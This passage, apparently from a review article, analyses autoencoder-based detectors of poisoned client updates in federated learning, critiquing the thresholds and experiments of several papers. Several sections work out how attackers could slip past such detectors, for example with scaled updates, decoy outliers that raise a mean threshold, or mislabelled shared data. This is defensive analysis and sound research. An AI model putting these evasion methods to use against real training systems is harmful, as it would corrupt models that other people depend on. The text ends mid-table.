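Here $\mu$ is the mean of the round's errors and $\sigma$ measures their spread. The server then runs the client's model on the data that client shared and converts the loss into a verification score $f_k$ with the same formula. This score should protect honest clients with unusual data. A client with only 3s and 8s may send weights unlike anyone else's, but its model should still do well on those digits.

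The server divides each kind of score by its total over all clients and combines the two into a credibility score

$$r_k = \beta\, \frac{e_k}{\sum_j e_j} + (1-\beta)\, \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the detector. Clients with below-average credibility count as Byzantine and get a score of zero, and the server rescales the remaining scores to add up to one.

Next the server adapts the detector by fine-tuning the autoencoder on the weights of the accepted clients, leaving out a fixed share with the highest credibility and the same share with the lowest. It then averages the accepted updates by credibility, instead of by amount of data as in FedAvg, and mixes the result with the previous global model. Finally, in a step called the unified update, it trains this mixture for one pass on the data that the accepted clients shared. The unified update raised accuracy by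 up to 35 percentage points when each client had a single class, so detection accounts for only part of BRCA's high accuracy.

The verification score matters because the detector alone can treat honest clients as attackers. Suppose eight of ten clients have the same low error and two have the same higher error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the eight each receive a detection score of $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and the two each receive $e^{-4} \approx 0.02$. These scores are the same whether the gap between the errors is huge or tiny, so two honest clients with slightly unusual data would score as low as two attackers.

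The adaptation is partly circular, because the server uses the detector's own scores to choose which updates to fine-tune it on. Once the server accepts a hostile update, fine-tuning makes the autoencoder better at rebuilding similar ones, and the attacker's error falls in the next round. If an honest client has unusual data, the server can reject its updates or trim them as extremes, so the autoencoder never learns from them and the client's error stays high. Trimming removes only the extremes, so an attacker whose credibility lies in the middle of the accepted group still influences the detector.

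The verification score makes the method less circular because it does not depend on the autoencoder. But it relies on data that the clients choose. An attacker who wants the model to classify 7s as 5s can share pictures of 7s with the label 5, and its poisoned model will score very well on them. If the server accepts the client, the server also trains the global model on those pictures during the unified update. The attackers in the experiments changed only the weights they sent, so the results don't show how well BRCA works when clients share false data.

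Sharing data also gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. If each client has 5,000 images, as on CIFAR-10, sharing even 1 per cent exposes 50, which on a phone could be private photographs. Zhai and colleagues found that sharing 1 per cent gave most of the benefit, since each further increase in the share added less than 2 per cent to accuracy on average. They point out that only the server sees the shared data, and leave better protection to future work.

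### Abnormal inputs that an autoencoder rebuilds well

Even if the server had perfectly clean, complete and current examples, training would only make the autoencoder good at rebuilding normal updates. Nothing in the loss stops it from rebuilding other updates just as well.

Bouman and Heskes prove for linear autoencoders that some inputs have zero error although they lie arbitrarily far from all the training data. After training to the optimum on centred data, a linear autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers rebuilds an input $x$ as $xVV^T$, where the columns of $V$ are the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most. Take any input of the form $a = cV^T$, where $c$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Since $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

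$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The autoencoder rebuilds $a$ exactly, however large the numbers in $c$ are.

The toy linear autoencoder with the code $z = (x_1 + 2x_2)/5$ and the rebuilt update $(z, 2z)$ had an error of 0.002 for the typical honest update (1, 2.1). An attacker who multiplies that update by ten sends (10, 21), which has a code of 10.4 and an error of only 0.2. The honest client with unusual data had an error of 1.8, so any cut-off that removes the attacker also removes this client. Common non-linear autoencoders can behave in the same way. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Bouman and Heskes explain that beyond the edge of the training data, each of these units may stay either on or off, and the whole network then acts like a linear one. The hidden layers of Li and colleagues' 2019 detector consist of such units.

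Bouman and Heskes also found the failure with real images. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on MNIST's 4s, 5s and 7s, searched the possible codes for areas of low error, and decoded a point there into an artificial image. The image did not look like any of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47. Whether this happened depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and the low-error areas sometimes vanished after one pass over the data and came back after the next. A server cannot tell from normal examples alone whether its detector has this fault. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for artificial anomalies with low errors before using an autoencoder, though this gets harder with longer codes.

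These experiments used images and simple numerical data, not client updates. In federated learning, an attacker needs an update that the autoencoder rebuilds and that also harms the model. The proof does not guarantee that such an update exists, but scaling up an honest update can produce one.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes both this failure and its opposite. If normal inputs lie on two lines that cross in a plane, a linear autoencoder that can rebuild both lines can also rebuild the whole plane, including anomalies between the lines. The paper calls this join blindness. If the code is too short to represent the plane, the autoencoder fits a compromise and rebuilds even normal inputs badly. The paper calls it meet preference when the autoencoder keeps what the groups have in common and loses what is peculiar to each. If honest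 clients with different digits send updates that form separate groups, a detector could therefore accept attacks that lie between the groups or, with a shorter code, exclude honest clients from some of the groups.

To narrow what the autoencoder can rebuild, Yamaç and colleagues train it on deliberately damaged examples. From a normal input $s$ they make a damaged copy $\tilde{s}$ at a distance $\delta$ from it. If $\hat{s}$ is what the autoencoder rebuilds from the copy and $d$ is the distance between two inputs, they add to the usual loss

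$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\{0,\ \alpha\delta - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\}$$

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the damaged copy until the distance reaches $\alpha\delta$. Another version adds a second autoencoder, trained in the same way on the codes of the first.

On the same three MNIST digits, a random anomaly scored higher than a random normal image 86.6 per cent of the time with Bouman and Heskes' autoencoder, and 89.3 per cent with a longer code. The new loss alone added only 0.4 points, and the full method reached 92.9 per cent. In another experiment, an ordinary VAE reconstructed strongly blurred photographs better than sharp ones, so it wrongly scored the sharp ones as more anomalous.

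The guarantee that Yamaç and colleagues prove covers only inputs near the damaged copies used in training, but in their experiments the method also helped with a kind of damage it was not trained on. They trained an autoencoder using blur, noise, resampling and compression as the damage. Although its training did not include rain, it scored rainy photographs above clean ones about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder. They did not test the method on client updates, where a server would have to choose kinds of damage without knowing whether training on them would help detect real attacks.

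### Activation maps from clients with different data

*FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) adapts FedCAM, the detector that examines activation maps, to non-iid data. On such data, FedCAM assigned similar errors to attackers and to the clients whose data was most unusual. It also excluded every client with an above-average error, which removes about half of the clients even when none is hostile.

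As in FedCAM, the server trains a copy of the model on the trigger images before the first round and fits a conditional VAE to the copy's activation maps. FL-CLEANER discards the maps from the first ten passes over the images, when the maps change most erratically, and uses those from the next ten. It subtracts the geometric median of each pass's maps from the maps in that pass. Ben Ghali and colleagues argue that the maps drift during training but their distances from the median stay much the same, so a detector trained on these differences should not go out of date.

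The differences are numerically very small, so training can mostly minimize the Kullback–Leibler penalty and leave the VAE's output almost independent of its input. To prevent this, the server trains the VAE without the penalty at first and introduces it gradually. The server also records the activations of all the model's layers, so it should be able to detect a client that swaps the output weights for two digits, an attack that FedCAM would not detect.

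To decide which clients to accept, the server sorts them by reconstruction error and starts with the lowest. It accepts the next client if the gap between their errors is at most

$$\delta = 0.3 \times (\text{largest error} - \text{smallest error})$$

and stops at the first larger gap. With errors of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 20, $\delta$ is 5.7, so the server accepts the first four clients and excludes the fifth.

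Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, with 30 per cent attackers and two kinds of non-iid data. It caught every attacker in four untargeted attacks without excluding an honest client, and it excluded fewer than 1 per cent of clients when there was no attack. They also tested it against two backdoor attacks. FL-CLEANER cut one backdoor's success rate on the targeted images from 95.4 to 0.2 per cent on MNIST, and another's from 100 to 0.3 per cent on FashionMNIST. In the other two combinations of attack and dataset, the backdoor hardly worked even without a defence, so those results are little evidence of how well FL-CLEANER stops backdoors.

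These are strong results, but the experiments did not test a weakness in the acceptance rule. Suppose the honest clients have errors of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and three attackers vary their attack strengths to produce errors of 10, 15 and 20. Then $\delta$ is again 5.7 and no gap is larger than 5, so the server accepts everyone. The attackers cannot calculate their errors exactly, because they do not have the server's VAE. But Ben Ghali and colleagues assume that the attackers know how the defence works, and trying a range of attack strengths is easy.

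Over-general reconstruction also remains a risk. The clustering assumes that the VAE responds to a hostile input more or less at random, but Bouman and Heskes have shown that autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly. FL-CLEANER does need less server data, 250 images for untargeted attacks and 500 for backdoors, but it took these from the test set, and Ben Ghali and colleagues did not report how the choice of images affects the results.

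### Condensed data from the clients

FedIDM, which Yang and colleagues compared with FLTrust, has no autoencoder. Each client makes a small set of synthetic images, called condensed data, and sends these to the server instead of real ones. It adjusts the synthetic images until a network with random weights extracts the same average features from them as from the real images. The server gets data that reflect what the clients hold, which largely solves the coverage problem.

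A malicious client can still contaminate the training data by putting false labels on its synthetic images. The server therefore trains a separate network to group the images by appearance, estimates how well each label fits its group, and replaces doubtful labels with the network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, this corrected 71 per cent of the false labels under one attack and 84 per cent under another, and changed fewer than 1 per cent of the correct ones.

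The server first uses the condensed data to train the global model. In the second stage, clients send updates as usual, and the server computes a new reference update from the condensed data in every round. Unlike a fixed detector, this reference cannot go out of date. The server blends each client's update with recent global updates and drops the client if the result points away from the reference. Among the remaining updates, it keeps one from each group of similar ones, evens out their lengths and removes those that cause the highest loss on the condensed data.

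Yang and colleagues used subtler attacks than most of the detector papers did. In LIE ("little is enough"), the attackers send the average honest update, shifted slightly in every coordinate. In STAT-OPT and DYN-OPT, they shift it in a harmful direction as far as they expect the defence to tolerate. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the final model misclassified when half the clients were malicious in half the rounds. Random guessing would misclassify 90 per cent.

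| Attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | FedIDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 82.0 | 88.7 | 36.9 | 14.1 |
| STAT-OPT | 90.0 | 74.4 | 34.0 | 13.9 |
| DYN-OPT | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.2 | 13.8 |

The comparison favours FedIDM in two ways. The trimmed mean relies on an honest majority, which did not exist in the attacked rounds, and FedIDM trains the global model on condensed data that plain FedAvg and the trimmed mean do not use. The filtering still matters, because FedIDM failed against DYN-OPT when Yang and colleagues replaced the filtering with a plain average.

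The attackers falsified only the labels of their condensed data. They could also have designed the synthetic images to mislead the server, which would be harder to correct. Synthetic images reveal less than the real ones that BRCA collects, but clients make them to resemble their private data, and Yang and colleagues do not measure how much the images reveal about that data. The final model became less accurate as the clients' data grew more skewed, because skew makes it harder to correct labels and evaluate updates.

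## From anomaly scores to decisions about clients

An autoencoder gives the server a reconstruction error for each client, which the server must then turn into a weight for that client's update. Li and colleagues' 2019 rule lowers a client's weight as its error rises, and their 2020 rule drops every client whose error is above the average for that round. Both rules compare a client with the others in the same round, so an honest client's weight depends partly on who else takes part.

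### Credit scores

In the 2019 paper, Li and colleagues turn the reconstruction error $Err_k$ of client $k$ into an anomaly score:

$$A_k = \frac{1 + Err_k}{1 + \min_j Err_j}$$

The client with the smallest error scores 1 and the others score more. The server then replaces FedAvg's weight $n_k/n$ with a credit score:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

The constant $L$ controls how strongly the rule penalizes a high anomaly score. With $L = 0$ the rule is FedAvg, and the experiments used $L = 2$. The table gives an example with three clients that have equal amounts of data.

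| Error | Anomaly score | Score to the power −2 | Weight | Weight if every error were 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.338 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.337 |
| 2.0 | 2.73 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.325 |

The third client loses most of its influence in the first case. In the second case, its error is still 20 times the first client's, but it keeps almost the full one-third weight that FedAvg would give it. When all the errors are far below 1, the 1 in the formula is so much larger than they are that the rule hardly distinguishes between the clients.

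How much less weight an attacker gets than an honest client can depend on how the server computes the error. Li and colleagues define the error as a squared distance, summed over all 3,000 coordinates of the surrogate vector, but they also call it the mean squared error, which would be 3,000 times smaller. Suppose the autoencoder is off by 0.01 per coordinate for an honest client and by 0.02 for an attacker. The summed errors are 0.3 and 1.2, so the attacker gets about a third of the honest client's weight. The mean errors are 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the two clients get practically the same weight.

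Li and colleagues recommend a large $L$ if one client holds a large share of the data. If the third client in the table had ten times as much data as each of the others, its weight would be 0.44 with $L = 2$ and 0.04 with $L = 5$. But the server relies on each client to report its own $n_k$, and a Byzantine client can report any number.

The credit score never reaches zero, so every attacker keeps some influence. Very large attacks still do little harm if the detector sees them. Suppose that an attacker adds a change of size $c$ to its update, that the autoencoder rebuilds none of this change, and that the other clients' errors are near zero. The attacker's error is then $c^2$, and with $L = 2$ its pull on the average is roughly proportional to

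$$\frac{c}{(1 + c^2)^2}$$

This is 0.25 for $c = 1$ and 0.001 for $c = 10$. It peaks at $c^2 = 1/3$, so the attacker does best with a modest change.

### The mean as a threshold

The 2019 paper also describes a hard version of the rule, in which the server drops every client whose anomaly score is above the mean or the median. Li and colleagues tested the version that uses the mean, with 20 clients per round, 30 per cent of them abnormal. Its accuracy was almost that of FedAvg without attackers. In the 2020 paper, they keep only the hard version. The server drops updates whose reconstruction error exceeds the round's average and weights the rest by amount of data. To justify dropping clients outright, they state for linear regression that the expected damage is proportional to the attackers' share of the total weight, so the server should give them none.

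A short calculation shows when the mean is a good threshold. Let a fraction $\delta$ of the clients be malicious, and let the mean error be $h$ among honest clients and $m$ among malicious ones. The threshold is then

$$\tau = (1-\delta)h + \delta m = h + \delta(m-h)$$

The threshold lies above the honest clients' mean score by $\delta$, the fraction of clients that are malicious, times the gap between the mean scores of the two groups. If 30 per cent of clients are malicious, an honest client's score can exceed the honest mean by up to 30 per cent of the gap before the server drops the client. With 2 per cent malicious, the margin shrinks to 2 per cent of the gap, so the rule excludes more honest clients when attackers are rarer.

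For example, let 100 clients take part, with honest errors spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and every attacker's error equal to 3. The detector separates the two groups perfectly, and any fixed threshold between 1.5 and 3 would make no mistakes. The mean gives these results:

| Attackers among 100 clients | Threshold | Honest clients dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 0 of 50 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 0 of 70 |
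| 20 | 1.4 | 8 of 80 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 27 of 90 |
| 2 | 1.04 | about 45 of 98 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 of 100 |

The server catches every attacker in each row, so a test that counted only missed attackers would show no failures. The rule also looks better against a more blatant attack. If the two attackers in the fifth row had errors of 31 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 1.6 and the server would keep every honest client.

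The 2020 experiments had between 20 and 50 malicious clients among the 100 in each round, the range where the mean works best as a threshold. A phone company would hope for far fewer. Non-iid data make detection harder because they spread out the honest clients' errors, so the gap between honest and malicious clients' errors must be larger.

A server might prefer a fixed threshold because it does not change with the number of attackers. Ben Ghali and colleagues think the server could choose one from the detector's training errors if the data were iid, but that with non-iid data those errors do not predict real clients' scores.

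### Rounds without attackers

A server that drops every client whose error is above the mean will drop at least one even when no client is malicious, unless all the errors are equal. Unequal errors can't all be at or below their mean. The number of clients dropped depends on how the errors are distributed. With a symmetric distribution, about half the clients are above the mean. If eight clients have errors of 1 and two have errors of 3, the mean is 1.4 and the server drops only the two.

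The second case may be more harmful, although it excludes fewer clients. FedAvg already trains on a random fraction of the clients in each round, so losing a different random half each time mostly slows training. But if the same two clients have the highest errors in every round because they alone hold pictures of 9s, the model never learns from those pictures. Repeatedly excluding the same clients also changes the average loss that training minimizes, which matters for any claim about convergence.

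Li and colleagues tested their 2020 detector with only honest clients. They report that both their method and the geometric median introduced "very little bias and negligible performance loss" compared with FedAvg. They give no figures for these runs and don't say how many clients the server dropped or whether it kept dropping the same ones.

The result suggests that dropping clients with above-average anomaly scores need not ruin a model. This is plausible for Li and colleagues' version of MNIST, where about 20 of the 100 clients hold any given digit. If the server dropped half the clients at random, some holders of every digit would almost certainly remain. If the server had excluded all the holders of one digit throughout training, accuracy would have fallen by about ten percentage points, far more than the negligible loss they reported.

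The runs are much weaker evidence about rare classes. If a class makes up 0.5 per cent of the test images, getting every one of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most half a point. The geometric median did well in these runs but lost about 16 points in Karimireddy and colleagues' test with progressively rarer digits, so Li and colleagues' data were probably too balanced to show what happens when a defence ignores a minority. Accuracy for each class, or on each excluded client's own data, would have been better evidence.

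### Hiding behind a larger error

The mean has the opposite fault when one error is enormous. Take ten clients, seven honest ones with errors of 1, two attackers with errors of 5 and a third attacker with an error of 100. The mean is

$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 2 \times 5 + 100}{10} = 11.7$$

The server drops only the third attacker. Without that attacker, the mean would have been 1.9, and the server would have dropped the other two attackers. Statisticians call this masking, because an extreme outlier hides milder ones.

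An attacker who controls several clients can arrange this on purpose. Suppose that in a round of 100 clients, 89 honest clients have errors of 1 and ten attackers have errors of 5. An eleventh attacker can protect all ten by sending an update with an error of 361, which raises the mean to 5. Because the error is a squared distance, this update only needs to be 19 times as far from its reconstruction as an honest update is, which is easy for a client that can send anything. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot learn the threshold in advance, since the server computes it after all the updates have arrived. But attackers can raise the threshold without knowing its exact value, because they supply some of the errors used to compute it.

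Ben Ghali and colleagues also warn that a high average can let attackers through, and they consider a single accepted Byzantine update enough to destroy the global model. This is true if the update can be arbitrarily large. But attackers who get through because of a high average must still keep their scores below the raised threshold, so they may need several rounds to do the same damage, unless they tamper with weights that the detector does not examine.

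The server could catch attackers that the first pass missed by applying the rule again after each exclusion, but it would need another rule for when to stop. In the example with ten clients, a second pass drops the two attackers with errors of 5, and the server then stops because the remaining seven errors are equal. In practice, honest clients' errors are never exactly equal, so the server would keep dropping clients until one was left.

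The median, which Li and colleagues suggested in 2019, is much harder to move with one huge error. But it removes about half the clients in every round, however many attackers there are. The credit score works better against this attack. With equal amounts of data and $L = 2$, the two moderate attackers would each get a weight of about 0.015, compared with 0.138 for each honest client, and the decoy would make almost no difference.

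### A higher threshold

*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) needs no server-side data. The server feeds random noise to every client's model, records how each layer responds and compares these responses using an autoencoder, which it trains in each round on the current global model's responses. To reduce false exclusions, *FedNIA* sets the threshold at $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the autoencoder's errors in that round and $\lambda$ is a constant, usually 2.

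A general inequality due to Cantelli limits how many clients this threshold can exclude. Whatever the errors are, the share of them at least $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda^2}$$

For $\lambda = 2$ this is a fifth in the worst case. If honest errors followed a normal distribution, the server would drop only about 2 per cent of honest clients. In a run with 100 honest clients, FedNIA's accuracy on handwritten characters lagged behind FedAvg's at first and later caught up. Hallaji and colleagues attribute the delay to the time the autoencoder needs to train.

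The same limit prevents the server from removing every attacker when there are many of them. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, the server can drop at most 19 clients, so at least 11 attackers remain even if the detector separates the two groups perfectly. Hallaji and colleagues assume only that attackers are a minority, but they tested shares from 2 to 20 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, the server cannot remove all ten attackers among their 50 clients in one round. A full fifth of the errors can reach the threshold only if they all lie exactly on it, and the server drops only clients whose errors are above it.

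A smaller $\lambda$ raises the limit, to half the clients at $\lambda = 1$, but also excludes more honest clients. Hallaji and colleagues chose $\lambda = 2$ by experiment. They say the inequality supports the form of the threshold but does not guarantee that an excluded client is malicious.

### Misjudging the number of Byzantine clients

These thresholds all implicitly assume how many clients are Byzantine. The median suits a round in which half of them are, and FedNIA's threshold suits one in which fewer than a fifth are. A server could instead estimate the number of Byzantine clients and drop that many of the clients with the highest errors. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) proposes such an estimate for a related task, in which clients help the server attach a set of likely answers to each prediction. The server looks for the number of honest clients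 that makes the honest clients' summary vectors most probable and the malicious clients' vectors least probable. Underestimating the number of malicious clients lets some of them in, while overestimating it excludes honest clients and shifts the overall distribution of the data.

Two papers analyze how a wrong guess about the number of Byzantine clients affects robust aggregation. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove that the more Byzantine clients a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) extend this result to any number of Byzantine clients.

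Let $n$ be the number of clients, $f$ the number that are really Byzantine and $\hat{f}$ the number the server allows for. Chen and colleagues call a rule $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates, its output is close to their average $\bar{x}_S$:

$$\|\text{output} - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

The condition covers every such set because the server does not know which clients are honest. If $\hat{f}$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large and training can diverge. If $\hat{f}$ is high enough, $\kappa$ must be at least

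$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n-f-\hat{f}}$$

and some rule achieves this up to a constant factor of 84.

A small example shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose ten honest clients each send one number, eight of them 0 and two of them 1, and the server allows for two Byzantine clients. From what the server receives, the eight clients that sent 0 could be all the honest ones. Their numbers are identical, so the condition forces the output to be exactly 0. The true average is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, all of it caused by allowing for Byzantine clients when there are none. The mean squared distance of the ten numbers from their average is 0.16, and the ratio of the squared error to this distance is 0.25, or $2/(10-0-2)$.

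The error also affects training. In the worst case, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss stays at roughly $\zeta^2\hat{f}/(n-f-\hat{f})$ or higher, where $\zeta^2$ is the upper bound on heterogeneity. Overestimating therefore does more harm when clients' data differ more. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using the trimmed mean, with 16 clients and attackers that sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

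| Byzantine clients allowed for | No attackers, nearly even data | No attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 43.7 |

Allowing for three attackers when there were four was about as bad as having no defence. Allowing for seven when there were none lowered performance by about 2 points on nearly even data and 22 on very uneven data.

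The size of that loss is a poor guide to how much a detector would lose, because the trimmed mean discards far more than a detector would. With an allowance of seven, it keeps only two of the 16 values in each coordinate. A detector that wrongly dropped seven clients would still average nine complete updates. The effect would probably be in the same direction, since excluding an honest client loses more unique information when clients' data differ.

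The lower limit on $\kappa$ applies only to rules that meet the robustness condition, and Li and colleagues do not show that their detectors do. The 2019 detector does not meet it, because an attacker who changes only the output layer can move the average arbitrarily far without raising the reconstruction error of its update. A detector that fails the condition can therefore avoid the penalty that Chen and colleagues prove, but it also lacks the protection that the condition provides.

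Server-side data can make it reasonable to accept some harm from attacks that resemble normal training in order to keep honest clients with unusual data. In the example with ten clients, a detector that had learned that both 0 and 1 were normal would keep everyone and return 0.2. This is the correct average if all ten clients are honest, but if the two clients at 1 are attackers imitating honest ones, the correct answer is 0.

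## Measured performance when clients' data differ

The first trained detectors did very well in experiments with non-iid data. In later experiments, some researchers found that defences get worse as the data become more skewed, while others claim that detection gets slightly better. The results depend heavily on the strength of the attacks, the number of clients and what the researchers measure.

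### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Li and colleagues tested their 2019 autoencoder on FEMNIST against sign flipping, added noise and gradient ascent. Under all three attacks, the detector led to a more accurate model than Krum, the trimmed mean or the geometric median did. Its lead over the geometric median was at least 10 per cent under sign flipping. The paper has only accuracy curves, so readers can't tell how many attackers the detector caught or how many honest clients it penalized.

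Li and colleagues tested their 2020 detector on three tasks, with 100 clients in each round. The clients trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a convolutional network on FEMNIST and a small recurrent network on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative. The data were non-iid in all three tasks, and each Sentiment140 client had one user's tweets. In the untargeted attacks, 30 or 50 of the 100 clients flipped signs or added noise. In the backdoor attacks, 20 clients were malicious on MNIST and 30 on the other two datasets. The table gives the detector's F1 scores.

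| Dataset | Added noise | Sign flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FEMNIST | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment140 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

If $TP$ is the number of attackers that the server excludes, $FP$ the number of honest clients it excludes and $FN$ the number of attackers it misses, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A score of 0.97 with 30 attackers means about two mistakes among the 100 clients, but it doesn't show which kind. The 0.87 for the FEMNIST backdoor could mean that the server excluded all 30 attackers and nine of the 70 honest clients, or that it missed seven attackers and excluded no honest clients. Li and colleagues also don't say whether they counted attackers or honest clients as the class to be found. If they counted honest clients, a server that accepted everyone would score 0.82.

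The large share of attackers also helped detection. In the earlier example of 100 clients whose errors separate perfectly, the server excludes every client whose error is above the mean. The F1 score is then 1.00 with 30 attackers, 0.83 with 20, 0.43 with 10 and 0.08 with 2. The errors on MNIST must have separated more widely, since the backdoor score was still 1.00 with 20 attackers.

Sentiment140 may also have been an easy test. It has about 1.6 million tweets (the paper says billion, apparently by mistake) from 660,120 users, or two to three tweets per user. A client that trains on so few tweets is unlikely to move far from the shared model, so honest clients' updates should lie close together even if the users differ a lot.

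In every test of an untargeted attack, the final model was more accurate with the detector than with Krum or the geometric median. Krum lost about the same accuracy whatever the attack, because it always kept a single client's biased update. The geometric median withstood added noise but failed against sign flipping.

### The CIFAR-10 test of 2021

Zhai and colleagues used a harder task, CIFAR-10, and far fewer clients (ten). The two Byzantine clients set every weight to 5, multiplied their weights by −5 or added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with one, two, five and all ten image classes per client. The table gives the range of the final model's accuracy, in per cent, across the three attacks. The earlier detector is Zhai and colleagues' version of Li and colleagues' design.

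| Classes per client | Krum | Geometric median | Earlier detector | BRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (iid) | 69.6–69.7 | 69.4–70.5 | 68.4–69.0 | 71.3–71.8 |
| 5 | 39.7–40.9 | 39.4–39.8 | 64.4–66.2 | 68.6–69.2 |
| 2 | 19.1–20.7 | 20.4–21.4 | 48.3–52.2 | 61.9–62.3 |
| 1 | 10.0–10.1 | 10.0 | 17.7–17.9 | 42.6–52.9 |

On iid data, the four methods' accuracies are within about three percentage points of one another. With two or five classes per client, the earlier detector is far more accurate than Krum and the geometric median, which is good evidence for using detection rather than robust aggregation. With one class per client, the earlier detector's accuracy falls to about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, while BRCA's stays between 43 and 53 per cent.

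The trimmed mean stayed close to 10 per cent even on iid data, which suggests that Zhai and colleagues set it up badly. Dropping the two largest and two smallest values in each coordinate would have removed both attackers' 5s.

Accuracy could have fallen to 18 per cent even if the earlier detector found the attackers. Each client made ten passes over its data in every round. In that time, a client with only pictures of ships learns to call everything a ship, and the average of eight such models may be poor. If the server excludes the two attackers and nobody else holds their classes, the model also can't learn those classes, which would limit its accuracy to 80 per cent. The table has no run of FedAvg without attackers, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the data alone.

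### Where BRCA's lead comes from

BRCA judges clients differently from the earlier detector and also adds the unified update, which is extra training on shared data. Zhai and colleagues measured the effect of this step by running BRCA with and without it. The next table compares the gain they credit to the unified update with BRCA's total lead in accuracy over the earlier detector, calculated here from their published accuracies.

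| Attack | Classes per client | BRCA minus earlier detector | Lead (points) | Reported gain from unified update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value | 1 | 52.9 − 17.8 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| Same value | 2 | 61.9 − 48.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Same value | 5 | 69.1 − 64.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Same value | 10 | 71.3 − 69.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Added noise | 1 | 52.7 − 17.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Added noise | 2 | 62.3 − 51.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
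| Added noise | 5 | 69.2 − 66.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Added noise | 10 | 71.5 − 68.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Sign flipping | 1 | 42.6 − 17.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Sign flipping | 2 | 62.1 − 52.2 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Sign flipping | 5 | 68.6 − 65.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Sign flipping | 10 | 71.8 − 68.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last two columns agree in all twelve rows, so without the unified update BRCA would have the same accuracy as the earlier detector, to a tenth of a point, for every attack and data setting tested. The accuracy table therefore shows no separate benefit from BRCA's better detection.

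The twelve ties are too exact to come from separately trained networks, which usually differ by a few tenths of a point just because they saw the examples in a different order. Most likely one set of results appears under two names. Zhai and colleagues may have calculated the unified update's gain by comparing BRCA with the earlier detector. Or the column for the earlier detector may come from BRCA with the unified update switched off, in which case the fall from 69 to 18 per cent is not evidence about Li and colleagues' design.

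The unified update could easily produce gains of this size. If each client shares 1 per cent of its 5,000 images, the server has 400 images from eight honest clients, covering eight classes even when each client holds only one. Training on this mixture corrects much of the bias that one-class clients introduce. A fair comparison would have given the earlier detector the same images and the same extra training pass.

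### Claims that skew makes detection easier

Zhai and colleagues' claim that their autoencoder detects attackers better on more skewed data rests on curves of its cross-entropy loss. The formula they print for this loss is

$$l = \sum_i y_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the detector's probability that client $i$ is honest, and $y_i$ is 1 for an honest client and 0 for a Byzantine one. The usual formula has a minus sign and a second term for the clients with $y_i = 0$. Without that term the Byzantine clients drop out of the sum, so the loss measures only how confidently the detector accepts honest clients. If Zhai and colleagues calculated the loss as printed, their curves are not direct evidence about catching attackers.

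The probabilities are also hard to interpret. In the earlier example with eight low errors and two high ones, the detector separates the groups perfectly, but its formula gives each honest client a probability of only 0.63.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026), in *TinyGuard*, make a similar claim about a detector that isn't trained on normal examples. The server reduces each client's update to a short list of statistics, such as its length, each layer's share of that length, the mean and skewness of its coordinates, and the share of coordinates close to zero. It then excludes clients whose lists are far from the median list.

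The experiment used MNIST with 50 clients, a fifth of which flipped the signs of their updates. It varied the skew by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. The distribution's parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the mixes are. At $\alpha = 0.1$, many clients have only one or two classes, while large values give nearly even mixes.

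| $\alpha$ | Detection precision | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 67.8 |
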